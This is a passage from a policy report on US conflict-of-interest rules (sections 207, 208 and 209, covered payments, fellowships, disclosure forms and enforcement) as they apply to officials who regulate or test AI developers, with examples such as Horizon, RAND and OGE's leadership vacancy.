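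From then on, she must stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the company's finances. This includes general rules as well as contracts and tests. An official who left a frontier developer last month may draft a rule for all frontier developers, but an official who has just started interviewing with one may not.

The Pentagon contracting officer left his job at an AI developer eight months ago and would like to return one day. For four more months, he needs permission to work on the company's contracts. After that he can work on them without permission, because hoping for a job there does not count as seeking one. If he then emails the company about a vacancy, he has to stop working on its contracts immediately. He probably also has to stop working on any competition in which it is bidding against other developers.

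An exception allows an official whose work affects a company only as part of an industry to send the company her CV and keep doing that work until the company expresses interest. Someone drafting a rule for all frontier developers could therefore apply to several of them and continue drafting until one expressed interest.

An official counts as seeking employment until either side turns the other down and all discussions have ended. If she sent an unsolicited CV and heard nothing, she no longer counts as seeking employment after two months. Even after talks fail, the agency can temporarily bar her from matters involving the company if outsiders would question her impartiality.

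Once talks become negotiations, section 208 also applies, so she needs a waiver to work on a matter that affects the company's finances. Before then, the agency can let her take part after weighing much the same factors it would for a former employer.

These rules do little about an official who treats a developer leniently because she hopes to work there later, but never contacts it about a job. The temptation is serious because AI companies pay much more than the government. Officials can't be effectively banned from wanting such jobs, so the government has to rely on limits that apply after they leave.

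### After leaving government

Section 207 of title 18, the criminal statute on former officials, does not stop anyone from joining a company that they tested or regulated. It mostly restricts contacting the government on someone else's behalf in order to influence it. The main limits are these:

| Who | Forbidden contacts | How long |
|---|---|---|
| All former officials | With the government, about a specific-party matter they personally and substantially worked on | For as long as the matter lasts |
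| All former officials | With the government, about a specific-party matter under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials | With their old agency, about any official action | One year |
| Very senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries | With their old agency or with top officials anywhere in the executive branch | Two years |

Whether an official counts as "senior" depends mostly on basic pay, and the threshold in 2025 was about $195,000. Most people who test models earn less than that, so they face no general ban on contacting their old agency. A CAISI evaluator could join OpenAI and call her old colleagues the next day about a new model, as long as she had neither worked on that matter nor been responsible for it.

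Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, oversaw its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, and The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* later listed her among Anthropic's recruits. If she worked personally on the Anthropic agreement, she is barred from trying to influence the government about it on the company's behalf for as long as the agreement lasts.

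It is unclear whether this ban covers the agreement that CAISI renegotiated in 2026. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the partnership was "ongoing" under an updated agreement. The ban continues if the new agreement is the old one with changes. If it is a separate deal, she may discuss it with the government. If she counted as a senior official, her one-year ban on contacting her old agency ended in February 2026.

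These limits cover only contacts with the government, so Kelly could advise Anthropic's negotiators in private at any time. Biden's pledge went further. It extended the one-year ban to two years for senior appointees and, during the first year, barred them from helping others make contacts they could not make themselves. No similar limit applies to people leaving now.

Another exception lets former officials contact the government solely to provide scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures that the agency accepts. An evaluator who has moved to a developer could use it to explain how the developer's model works. But explaining why a test result is misleading may be both technical information and an attempt to change the result.

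Such moves are common. Matt Clifford, who advised the UK government on AI, also went to Anthropic. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials when it launched in August. Nine days later it listed more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta, according to the project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

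The tracker covers only people from the Biden administration, so it cannot show whether they moved to AI companies more often than Trump's officials. It also defines the AI industry broadly to include chipmakers, consultants, lobby groups and venture capital firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta account for 45 people, less than half of the total. The tracker counts job moves, which do not necessarily breach section 207.

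Joel Meyer helped set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Katrina Mulligan went from the Pentagon to leading OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Jobs like these can involve the contacts that section 207 restricts. But for officials who left when Biden's term ended in January 2025, the one-year limit expired in January 2026, so most of them may now approach their old agencies about new business.

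The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic president to keep such people out of senior AI posts. The impartiality rule would not require that. For a year after leaving OpenAI, an official who returned to government with no shares in the company would need permission to work on its contracts and tests. The official could still help write rules for the whole industry from the first day in the job.

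## Pay from developers and safety funders

Specialists who leave an AI developer for the government usually take a large pay cut. Their former employer may want to offset part of the loss, and a charity that wants more AI experts in government may offer to pay them. Section 209 of title 18 makes many such payments a crime, but it leaves companies and charities several legal ways to provide support.

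### The ban on outside pay

The U.S. Code's *Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States* (section 209) forbids executive-branch employees from taking a salary, or an addition to their salary, from a private source for doing their government jobs. The payer also commits a crime, and the maximum penalties are the same as under section 208. The ban applies whatever the employee works on. If a developer topped up a CAISI evaluator's salary, both would break section 209 even if she never did anything that affected the company.

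Section 209 bans outside pay only when it is for the government job. It does not apply to an evaluator who is paid to teach a weekend course, though other ethics rules limit outside work. It would bar a safety funder from paying her a monthly stipend to make up for her low government salary.

The U.S. Code lists several exceptions:

- Employees may stay in a former employer's genuine pension, health, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan.
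- Special government employees and unpaid employees may take outside pay for their government work.
- A company can keep paying staff whom it lends to an agency under a formal exchange programme in chapter 37 of title 5.
- A company can pay a reservist on active duty the wages she would have earned at work.

The second exception covers a part-time White House adviser who has a consulting contract with a developer or a stipend from a safety funder. She can keep the money, but because she still has a business relationship with the payer, she would need permission to work on any contract or test to which it is a party. Section 208 would also bar her from working on matters that directly affect her pay.

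### Boeing's payments to departing executives

Section 209 does not specify when the payment must be made. In 1981 and 1982, five Boeing executives left for senior federal jobs, and Boeing paid them a total of $485,000 to reduce their financial losses. One of them, who became an assistant secretary of the Navy, estimated that leaving would cost him about $825,000, including stock options and retirement benefits. Boeing paid him $183,000.

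All five received the money before they became government employees. None promised to return to Boeing, and none took part in a procurement decision that affected it. The government sued for the money in 1986, lost at trial and won on appeal.

In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Boeing and the executives, though three justices did not join the main opinion. The majority reasoned that section 209 forbids paying "any such officer or employee", which most naturally means someone who already has the job. When Congress rewrote the bribery law in 1962, it expressly covered people whom the government had chosen but not yet appointed, but it added nothing similar to section 209. The Court resolved any remaining doubt in the defendants' favour because the statute is criminal.

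The majority also considered three reasons for the ban, which it took from a 1960 report by New York City's bar association. An outside payer can threaten to stop paying, the employee may favour the payer without any threat, and colleagues and the public will be suspicious of the arrangement. A single payment with no conditions gives the payer nothing to cut off later. The employee might still be grateful, but the Court thought other rules could address this by keeping her out of matters involving her old employer. It also wanted companies to be able to encourage skilled staff to join the government.

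Under *Crandon*, a developer can pay a departing researcher $200,000 the day before she starts at CAISI without breaking section 209, but if it pays her the day after she starts, both the developer and the researcher may be committing a crime. A payment in return for a favourable test result would be bribery on either day, as long as the government had already told her she had the job.

### Faster vesting and the two-year recusal

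A payment that is legal under *Crandon* can still bar an official from working on matters involving her former employer for two years. The Code of Federal Regulations imposes this restriction after a "covered payment", which is cash, shares or anything else worth more than $10,000. The employer must also have decided on the payment after learning that she was a candidate for a government job, and the payment must fall outside its normal pay and benefits programme. In the regulation's example, a company's vice president becomes an ambassador. His regular severance pay does not count, but a special $50,000 payment from the board to thank him does.

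The recusal covers only specific-party matters in which the former employer is a party or represents one. It runs from the day the official receives the payment. The agency head can waive it only after finding in writing that the payment was too small to make a reasonable person doubt the official's impartiality.

OGE tightened this rule in 2024. The older version (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) covered only payments made before someone entered government, and it accepted any written pay programme. The rule now also covers payments made after entry, and it no longer accepts a written programme that treats employees who leave for government better than others who leave.

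The change matters to AI developers because they pay staff in shares that vest over several years. Suppose the CAISI evaluator had another $1 million of unvested stock, which she would normally lose by resigning. Her developer could let her keep it in several ways:

| What the developer does | Covered payment? | Section 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a written plan that vests the shares of everyone who leaves after four years | No | No violation |
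| Follows a written policy that vests shares early only for staff who join the government | Probably | No violation if she gets the shares before she starts |
| Votes to vest her shares after CAISI offers her a job, and delivers them before she starts | Yes | No violation |
| Makes the same decision but delivers the shares a month after she starts | Yes | Possible crime |

The developer could argue that it decided on the payment when it wrote the policy, before it knew about her CAISI job. But if that argument worked, OGE's change to the rule on written programmes would achieve very little.

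If she resigned and received the shares on 1 March 2027, then started at CAISI on 1 April, she would have to stay out of tests of the developer's models until 1 March 2029. Selling the shares would not shorten this two-year period. Without the special payment, the ordinary one-year rule would keep her out only until March 2028, and her agency could let her take part sooner.

The developer might instead let her shares keep vesting while she works at CAISI. Section 209 allows this if she stays in a genuine stock plan on terms open to other former staff. A special extension for her would look more like pay for her new job. Either way, the shares would be a financial interest under section 208.

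The two-year rule applies only to payments from former employers, including clients for whom the official worked as a consultant. If a safety funder that had never employed her gave her $100,000 the day before she started, neither the two-year rule nor section 209 would apply. This is a gap, because a wealthy funder can earn an official's gratitude as easily as a former employer can, and the official would have to raise the payment with her ethics office herself.

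### Fellows on loan to agencies

Congress has also allowed outside organisations to lend employees to federal agencies and keep paying them while they work there, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. This is a much closer tie than Boeing's one-time payments.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* opens the scheme to state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits, but not to ordinary companies. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is providing research, advice, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more.

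The agency can give the fellow a temporary appointment and put her on its own payroll, or it can take her on detail, in which case the nonprofit remains her employer. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency and the nonprofit negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost.

The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* applies sections 207, 208 and 209 to people on detail, but also allows their outside employer to pay them. The two provisions are consistent if the employer may pay what the detail agreement allows but nobody else may add to it. On that reading, a safety funder that sent a monthly bonus directly to a fellow on detail from a nonprofit would risk breaking section 209.

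Nonprofits can also support fellows at agencies that have their own authority to take unpaid staff, because section 209 exempts employees who receive no pay from the agency. Section 208 and the impartiality rule still apply to these fellows.

A fellow on detail has to treat the nonprofit's financial interests as her own, because she still works for it. The same applies to a fellow with a temporary appointment if she has a right to return to the nonprofit. OPM says the loan agreement should include that right. Either fellow could still draft a rule requiring developers to test their models, because such a rule would rarely affect the nonprofit's finances directly.

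The loan scheme is a poor fit for fellowships meant to bring new people into government. A fellow must normally have spent at least 90 days in a career position at the nonprofit before the loan starts, and OPM, the federal personnel office, warns agencies not to use the scheme "to facilitate career changes". Nobody outside government can easily check how well agencies follow this advice. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that even OPM lacked complete and accurate data on how agencies use the scheme.

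### Fellows in Congress

Sections 208 and 209 do not cover congressional staff, so a nonprofit can pay someone to work for a senator without arranging a personnel loan. The Code of Federal Regulations lists bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office as possible hosts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but not the offices of senators or representatives. Press accounts nonetheless often cite the Act as the authority for congressional fellowships too.

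The Senate and House each have their own rules for outsiders who work in their offices. Senate Rule 41 requires an outsider who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The House Ethics Manual tells offices not to give sponsored fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, other than through what the fellows learn. The ethics committees interpret these rules, and much depends on what they count as a benefit. A contract for the sponsor would clearly count, but a law that the sponsor's donors support is much harder to classify.

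### The Horizon fellowships

The best-known AI fellowships come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a safety nonprofit that places technology specialists in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Some fellows worked for three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, and others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. One had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers.

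Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular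 worldview. This is some evidence that the funder hoped to attract people who agreed with it, but not that it told them what to do in government.

Levine also said that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before Horizon could pay fellows itself. If Open Philanthropy paid an early fellow directly, she may have had a covered relationship with it, as well as any she had with Horizon. Her relationship with Open Philanthropy would have mattered only when it was a party to a matter or represented a party.

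The programme has grown since then. In its 2025 review, quoted by Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon said its programmes had helped more than 150 people move into emerging technology policy in three years. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the Commerce Department and the White House. One fellow studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers them, and another supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both received offers to stay in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed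 in policy or public service.

Section 208 would have barred the Commerce fellow from working on chip export controls if she had owned a large stake in a chipmaker, because the controls affect a small class of companies. Her tie to Horizon would not have barred her, because the controls do not directly affect Horizon's income. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that host offices decide what fellows work on. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows doubt the case for export controls.

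Horizon's money now comes from more sources, but it is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants from tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%) of this. Nearly 60% came through charities that manage donor-advised funds, and filings usually list such grants under the charity's name rather than the donor's. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money. That policy rules out direct company grants, but an AI company's founder could still give through a donor-advised fund without the public knowing. A fellow who does not know who the donors are cannot easily favour them, but outsiders cannot tell whether she knows who they are.

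### RAND

RAND, a policy research organisation, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Politico reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Also that April, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed allies a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He stressed in the email that the plan was not a RAND report. RAND confirmed the email and said that the plan was not yet final when he sent it and that RAND's guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis.

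Alstott was not a government employee at the time, so neither section 208 nor section 209 applied to his proposal. Think tanks ordinarily give Congress policy ideas, and a congressional office can discount advice more easily when it knows who paid for it. Stronger disclosure would address this problem better than recusal, because an outside adviser has no official duties to give up.

A RAND employee on loan to an agency has to stay out of many decisions about research budgets and contracts, because RAND runs federally funded research centres and earns much of its income from government contracts. A Horizon fellow in the same office would have to avoid far fewer decisions. Neither would have to stay out of a matter merely because Coefficient Giving cared about it.

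Matheny also had a personal link to a developer through Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He joined the trust in September 2023. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee" and said it had reviewed the role for conflicts. Anthropic later said he left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. If he had entered government while still a trustee, the trust's financial interests would have counted as his own under section 208, even if he owned no Anthropic shares.

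### From the funder to Anthropic

Critics often describe Horizon and RAND as part of the AI industry because their main early funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. This claim depends on several separate interests.

The financial tie to OpenAI is weak. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but Levine said this was a grant to support safety work, not an investment. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, but that deal gave neither Moskovitz nor his charity a stake in OpenAI.

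The Anthropic link is stronger, because Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. He told Politico in 2023 that all returns would go back into his philanthropy. Press reports in 2025 said that he had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. The transfer would keep him from getting richer if Anthropic did well, but his causes, which include safety nonprofits, would still have more money.

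Open Philanthropy's leaders also had personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Karnofsky was still Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023 and left in 2024. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

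For a Horizon fellow on loan to a federal agency, the rules treat these links as follows:

| Link | Whose interest it is | Does a rule reach the fellow? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon pays the fellow | The fellow's and Horizon's | Yes, because Horizon's finances count as hers |
| Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures funds Horizon | Horizon's | Only if her work would directly and predictably affect the grants |
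| Moskovitz's Anthropic stake | His, or that of the nonprofit that holds it | No |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Amodei | Karnofsky's and Amodei's | No |

If Karnofsky himself joined the government, his wife's Anthropic shares would count as his, and he would need a waiver to help write a rule for frontier developers. But an official does not acquire a financial interest just because someone at the organization that funds her employer has one.

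The family tie is a fairer criticism of Open Philanthropy than of the fellows. Someone who helped set its AI strategy had a household interest in a company that the strategy could affect, and a careful charity would want rules for that. To show that a fellow also had a conflict, critics would have to show that the funder influenced her work. Levine and Zwetsloot denied that Open Philanthropy directed fellows, and Politico did not report that it had instructed any of them.

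Critics also disagree with the funder about who would gain from its preferred policies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that licensing would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because few others could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on those companies but not on smaller ones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that year. The critics claim that the network's policies serve its investments, but they have not shown that licensing would raise Anthropic's value.

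### Fellows paid for by technology companies

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), pay for congressional technology fellows. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a group of AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate.

Legally, those fellows were in almost the same position as Horizon's, because a nonprofit chose and paid them and the donors were not their employers. But the companies had a much more direct financial interest in AI laws than Open Philanthropy did. If Horizon's funding creates a financial conflict, a fellowship funded by OpenAI creates a more serious one. The argument against Horizon has to rest mainly on its funder's policy views rather than on a financial conflict.

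A company that pays an official directly faces stricter rules. It cannot lend her to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and section 209 bars it from paying her for regular government work unless an exception applies. The exception for exchanges under chapter 37 applies only if the agency offers such an exchange. An OpenAI engineer on exchange would still be OpenAI's employee, so she would have to stay out of tests of its models, contracts it was seeking and rules for frontier developers.

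The company could avoid most of these limits by giving the same money to a nonprofit that runs a fellowship programme. If the nonprofit chose a fellow with no shares in the company and no job there, section 208 would let her help write the rules for frontier developers. A donation for one named official's salary would be riskier, because section 209 also covers anyone who "makes any contribution to" an employee's salary. A general donation to the programme probably would not violate section 209. Extending the rules to large donors would prevent this workaround, but it would also affect universities and other research organisations that depend on a few large donors. A narrower rule could require the nonprofit to tell the host office who funds the fellowship, and bar the fellow from specific-party matters involving any donor that supplies most of the money.

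## Disclosure, recusal in practice and enforcement

These rules work only if someone in the agency knows what an official owns and who has paid her. Most of that information comes from the official herself. Senior officials report it on OGE Form 278e, which is public, and many less senior officials report it on OGE Form 450, which is confidential.

### The public and confidential forms

*Public filer defined*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the public disclosure form from the President, the Vice President, anyone in a job above GS-15 (the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale) and political staff in confidential or policy-making jobs. People paid outside that scale also file it if their basic pay is at least 120% of the lowest GS-15 rate (roughly $150,000). CAISI's director would almost certainly be a public filer, and some of its better-paid researchers might be too.

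The confidential form is for people below that level whose decisions matter to private companies. In one Code of Federal Regulations example, an engineer has to file because he can make a plant stop discharging wastewater. A CAISI evaluator cannot stop a model's release, but an agency can require the form from anyone whose duties could create a conflict. Special government employees also file the confidential form unless they have to file the public one. Fewer than 1% of the special government employees who file use the public form, so outsiders can't see what most of these part-time advisers own.

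| | Form 278e | Form 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed in 2025 | 32,883 | 407,009 |
| First report due | 30 days after starting | 30 days after starting |
| Annual report due | 15 May | 15 February |
| Value of each asset | In ranges | Not required |
| Separate reports of trades | Yes | No |
| Open to the public | Yes | No |

The filing counts come from the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*, and the May deadline comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements, filing dates, and extensions*. Senate-confirmed officials file their first report as nominees.

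A public filer lists every investment worth more than $1,000, including each stock inside a brokerage account, and the exact amount of any salary or fee above $200. She also lists outside positions, debts and agreements about future jobs. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Appendix A* counts stock options and restricted stock units as assets, so equity from a frontier developer should appear even if the official cannot sell it yet. A former Horizon fellow would name Horizon as her employer but would not have to name Coefficient Giving or any other Horizon donor.

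Public filers must also report most trades of more than $1,000 in stocks and other securities. They must file within 30 days of learning of a trade, and no later than 45 days after it. They filed 21,780 of these reports in 2025. The late fee is $200, and agencies waived it about four times as often as they collected it.

An ethics official should review each form within 60 days of receiving it. Someone who joined CAISI and took the full 30 days to file could therefore test models for three months before anyone looked at her holdings, and until then she would have to spot any conflict herself.

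Public access to an official's financial disclosure report depends on the official's post. OGE's website carries the reports of the President and Vice President, and visitors can also find or request the reports and ethics agreements of Senate-confirmed officials there. To see any other public filer's report, a reporter must send a request form to the official's agency, as the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Who Files, Where They File, and How to Access Their Documents* explains. Agencies can release confidential reports only under a court order or a few other legal exceptions, and they normally destroy them after six years, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Custody of and denial of public access to confidential reports* (2023).

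A reporter can look up Emil Michael's investments online because the Senate confirmed him. CAISI's director needs no Senate vote, so the reporter would have to ask the Commerce Department for the director's disclosure. If an evaluator files the confidential form, the reporter can't see it.

### What a value range hides

The lowest range on the public form is $1,001 to $15,000. The next ranges end at $50,000, $100,000, $250,000, $500,000, $1 million, $5 million, $25 million and $50 million, and the top range is anything over $50 million.

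Suppose a senior Commerce official reports Alphabet stock worth $15,001 to $50,000 and helps draft a testing rule for all frontier developers. Section 208's exemption for this kind of rule allows up to $25,000 in any one company. She has done nothing wrong if she owns $20,000 of the stock, but may have committed a crime if she owns $40,000 and has no waiver. The form doesn't show which amount she owns. Her ethics official can ask her for the exact figure, but a reporter has no right to it.

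The ranges reveal far less when only the official's spouse or dependent child owns the asset, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interests in property* then makes "over $1 million" the top range. An official whose husband owns $1.1 million of stock in an AI developer would report the same range as one whose husband owns $400 million of it.

The value of private stock is even harder to read from a form. The filer may give a good-faith estimate, or use a recent appraisal, the company's book value or the price she paid. If she can't estimate the value, she can write that it is "not readily ascertainable". An early engineer who paid $5,000 for shares now worth $5 million could apparently report the purchase price, as long as she gave the purchase date. This may explain part of the large gap between the value Michael disclosed for his xAI stake and the price he got for it.

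### How an official steps aside

An official who realises she has a conflict must do whatever is needed to stay out of the matter. Under the Office of Government Ethics rule on impartiality, she may tell a supervisor, her co-workers or an ethics official, orally or in writing.

A recused official in a busy office needs help, because people will keep sending her matters covered by the recusal. *Guidelines for Gatekeepers*, an OGE handout, describes the usual arrangement. The agency picks a colleague to act as gatekeeper. The gatekeeper learns the names of the people and organisations covered by the recusal, screens the official's messages, and redirects anything about them to another employee.

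If a former Anthropic researcher ran CAISI, her gatekeeper would watch for requests from Anthropic, its lawyers and anyone else representing it. A request to discuss a test of Claude would go to someone who did not report to her on that subject. Conversation would be much harder to screen. CAISI's evaluators presumably share tools and discuss each other's results, so a recused evaluator is likely to hear how her former company's model is doing. Hearing this would not count as participating in the test, but suggesting a change to it could.

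Most recusals leave no written record. An official needs a written statement only if she must show that she complied with an ethics agreement, or if her supervisor or an ethics official requires one. OGE calls a written note "often prudent" but does not require it. This makes sense for an agency with thousands of minor conflicts, where an employee can pass a file to a colleague. But an outsider who asks for an evaluator's recusal statement may learn that none exists, which does not show whether she stayed out of the test.

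Records of compliance are better for Senate-confirmed officials. In 2002 the U.S. Office of Government Ethics began requiring agencies to send it evidence that these appointees had kept certain promises to recuse. The officials now sign a certificate of compliance with their ethics agreements, and in November 2026 the office added a second form for those with more than one deadline.

The certificates can help outsiders challenge an official. Todd Blanche, the Justice Department official who owned crypto assets, certified that he had stayed out of matters affecting his investments until he sold them. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that he had broken section 208. The group compared his certificate and financial reports with the date of a department policy that favoured the crypto industry. It could do this because Blanche's holdings and certificate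 were public and the policy was openly his, but outsiders would have no such evidence if an evaluator quietly softened a test report.

### Who enforces the rules

Each agency has a designated ethics official who runs its programme, reviews forms and advises staff. In 2025, 76% of these officials spent no more than a quarter of their time on ethics.

The agency or its inspector general investigates suspected breaches. Inspectors general are internal watchdogs who can examine an agency's records and interview its staff. In September 2026, the Interior Department's inspector general cleared an official over work involving his former employer in the oil industry. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Interior watchdog clears official over agency work involving his former oil industry* that the office had come under scrutiny because of a political appointee installed there, but that its former leader said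 the outcome "seems legitimate".

An agency must refer a possible crime to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The agency can discipline the employee either way. OGE oversees the system and can order an agency to correct a problem. If the agency refuses, OGE can report it to the President and Congress, but OGE cannot prosecute anyone.

In 2025, agencies made 141 referrals to the Justice Department for possible breaches of several laws, including section 208 and the laws on outside pay, former officials and financial disclosure. By the end of the year, the department had accepted 8, declined 121 and not yet decided on 12.

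*The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs* (Dylus-Yukins and Payne, 2026), a Campaign Legal Center analysis, reports that the Justice Department declined 94% of referrals, excluding pending cases. Including them lowers the share to 86%. Dylus-Yukins and Payne saw a sign of "waning interest" at the Justice Department, but they gave no rate for earlier years, so the claim is hard to judge. The Treasury Department made 81 of the referrals, and the Justice Department declined all but six. The other agencies made 60 in total, close to the government-wide average of 56 a year under Biden.

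Prosecutions under section 208 are very rare. TRAC, a research group that collects federal enforcement records, had counted two in fiscal year 2026 by August. The count may leave out cases in which section 208 was a secondary charge, but it is tiny for a government with about four million employees. Nearly everyone may obey the law, or breaches may seldom come to light, or prosecutors may struggle to prove what an official knew and did.

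An official who breaks the rules is much more likely to face discipline. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics counted the following disciplinary actions in 2025:

| Rule broken | Disciplinary actions |
|---|---|
| All standards of conduct | 1,098 |
| Misuse of position | 506 |
| Impartiality | 58 |
| Conflicting financial interests (OGE's regulations) | 22 |
| Seeking other employment | 3 |
| Section 208 (counted separately) | 12 |

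Few of these actions involve the rules that matter most for AI officials. Agencies find it easier to catch someone who misuses a government car or computer than someone who treats a former employer leniently. A case can also end when the employee leaves, and an AI specialist could easily find another job. In 28 of the 141 referrals, the employee left before the agency decided whether to act.

Agencies were also lenient about missing forms. By the end of 2025, officials had failed to file 418 of the public reports due that year, up from 110 in 2024. Dylus-Yukins and Payne describe these as "never filed", though some may have arrived later. Agencies reported none of these officials to the Attorney General. Special government employees who worked as experts or consultants, the category that best fits a part-time AI adviser, had filed only 73% of the public reports due from them.

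### OGE without a permanent director

David Huitema began a five-year term as OGE's director in December 2024, and Trump removed him on 10 February 2025 (CBS News, *Trump ousts director of Office of Government Ethics*).

Three acting directors followed in 2025, all from outside the office. They were Doug Collins, the veterans affairs secretary; Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative; and Eric Ueland, a White House official. Earlier acting directors had all come from OGE's staff, according to POGO's *White House Official Doubling as Ethics Czar Sparks Concern*. Don Fox, a former acting director, told POGO that a political appointee might give in to White House pressure to approve a nominee's disclosure form, while a career official could refuse.

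Ueland stopped serving in early December 2025, when the 300-day legal limit for an acting director ran out, leaving OGE with no director of any kind. Seven senators wrote in May that OGE "simply cannot fulfill its role" without one (Schiff, 2026, *Letter from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to WH on OGE Director Vacancy*). This was too strong, because career staff were still issuing guidance and published the annual survey of agencies that month. But an office without a director is in a poor position to order a cabinet department to correct a problem, or to tell the White House that an adviser's disclosure is inadequate.

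In June 2026 Trump nominated Michael Chamberlain, who served in his first administration, to head the ethics office. Chamberlain founded Protect the Public's Trust, a group that often raised ethics concerns about Biden's appointees, according to *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office* (Bogardus, 2026). *Oppose Political Operative Michael Chamberlain for Ethics Czar*, a campaign page by 5 Calls, objects that he is the first nominee for the job who is not a lawyer. His experience filing ethics complaints is relevant, but he gained almost all of it pursuing the other party. He has had a hearing, but the Senate had not voted on his nomination as of late November.

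The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Agency Leadership* page listed Keith Sonderling as acting director in early December 2026. Chamberlain's nomination probably made that possible, because the 300-day limit does not apply while a nomination is pending.

The White House ethics staff has also shrunk, from 18 officials in 2024 to 4 in 2025, according to Dylus-Yukins and Payne. Those four would have to deal with any conflicts among its AI advisers. Agencies issued 249 waivers under (b)(1) in 2025, about twice the annual average for the previous four years. Some of the increase may reflect the number of new appointees in an administration's first year, an effect that a four-year average would hide.

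Inspectors general are weaker too. CREW, a watchdog group critical of Trump, counted 40 Senate-confirmed oversight posts, most of them inspectors general, and found 22 vacant in November 2026 (*Trump's gutting of oversight bodies makes Congress's role more critical*). It also cited figures showing that inspectors general in cabinet departments issued 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024.

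### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

Disclosure and recusal rules are based on the assumption that a financial tie can change what an official does. Nobody has tested this on officials who work on AI, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a close comparison. It asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and it has long published many of the experts' financial ties.

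*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for the company behind the drug were 1.49 times as high for members with a financial tie only to that company as for members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, a member with such a tie would have about a 60% chance.

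The effect was much larger for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Their odds of favouring it were almost five times as high, which would turn an even chance into about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had odds 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

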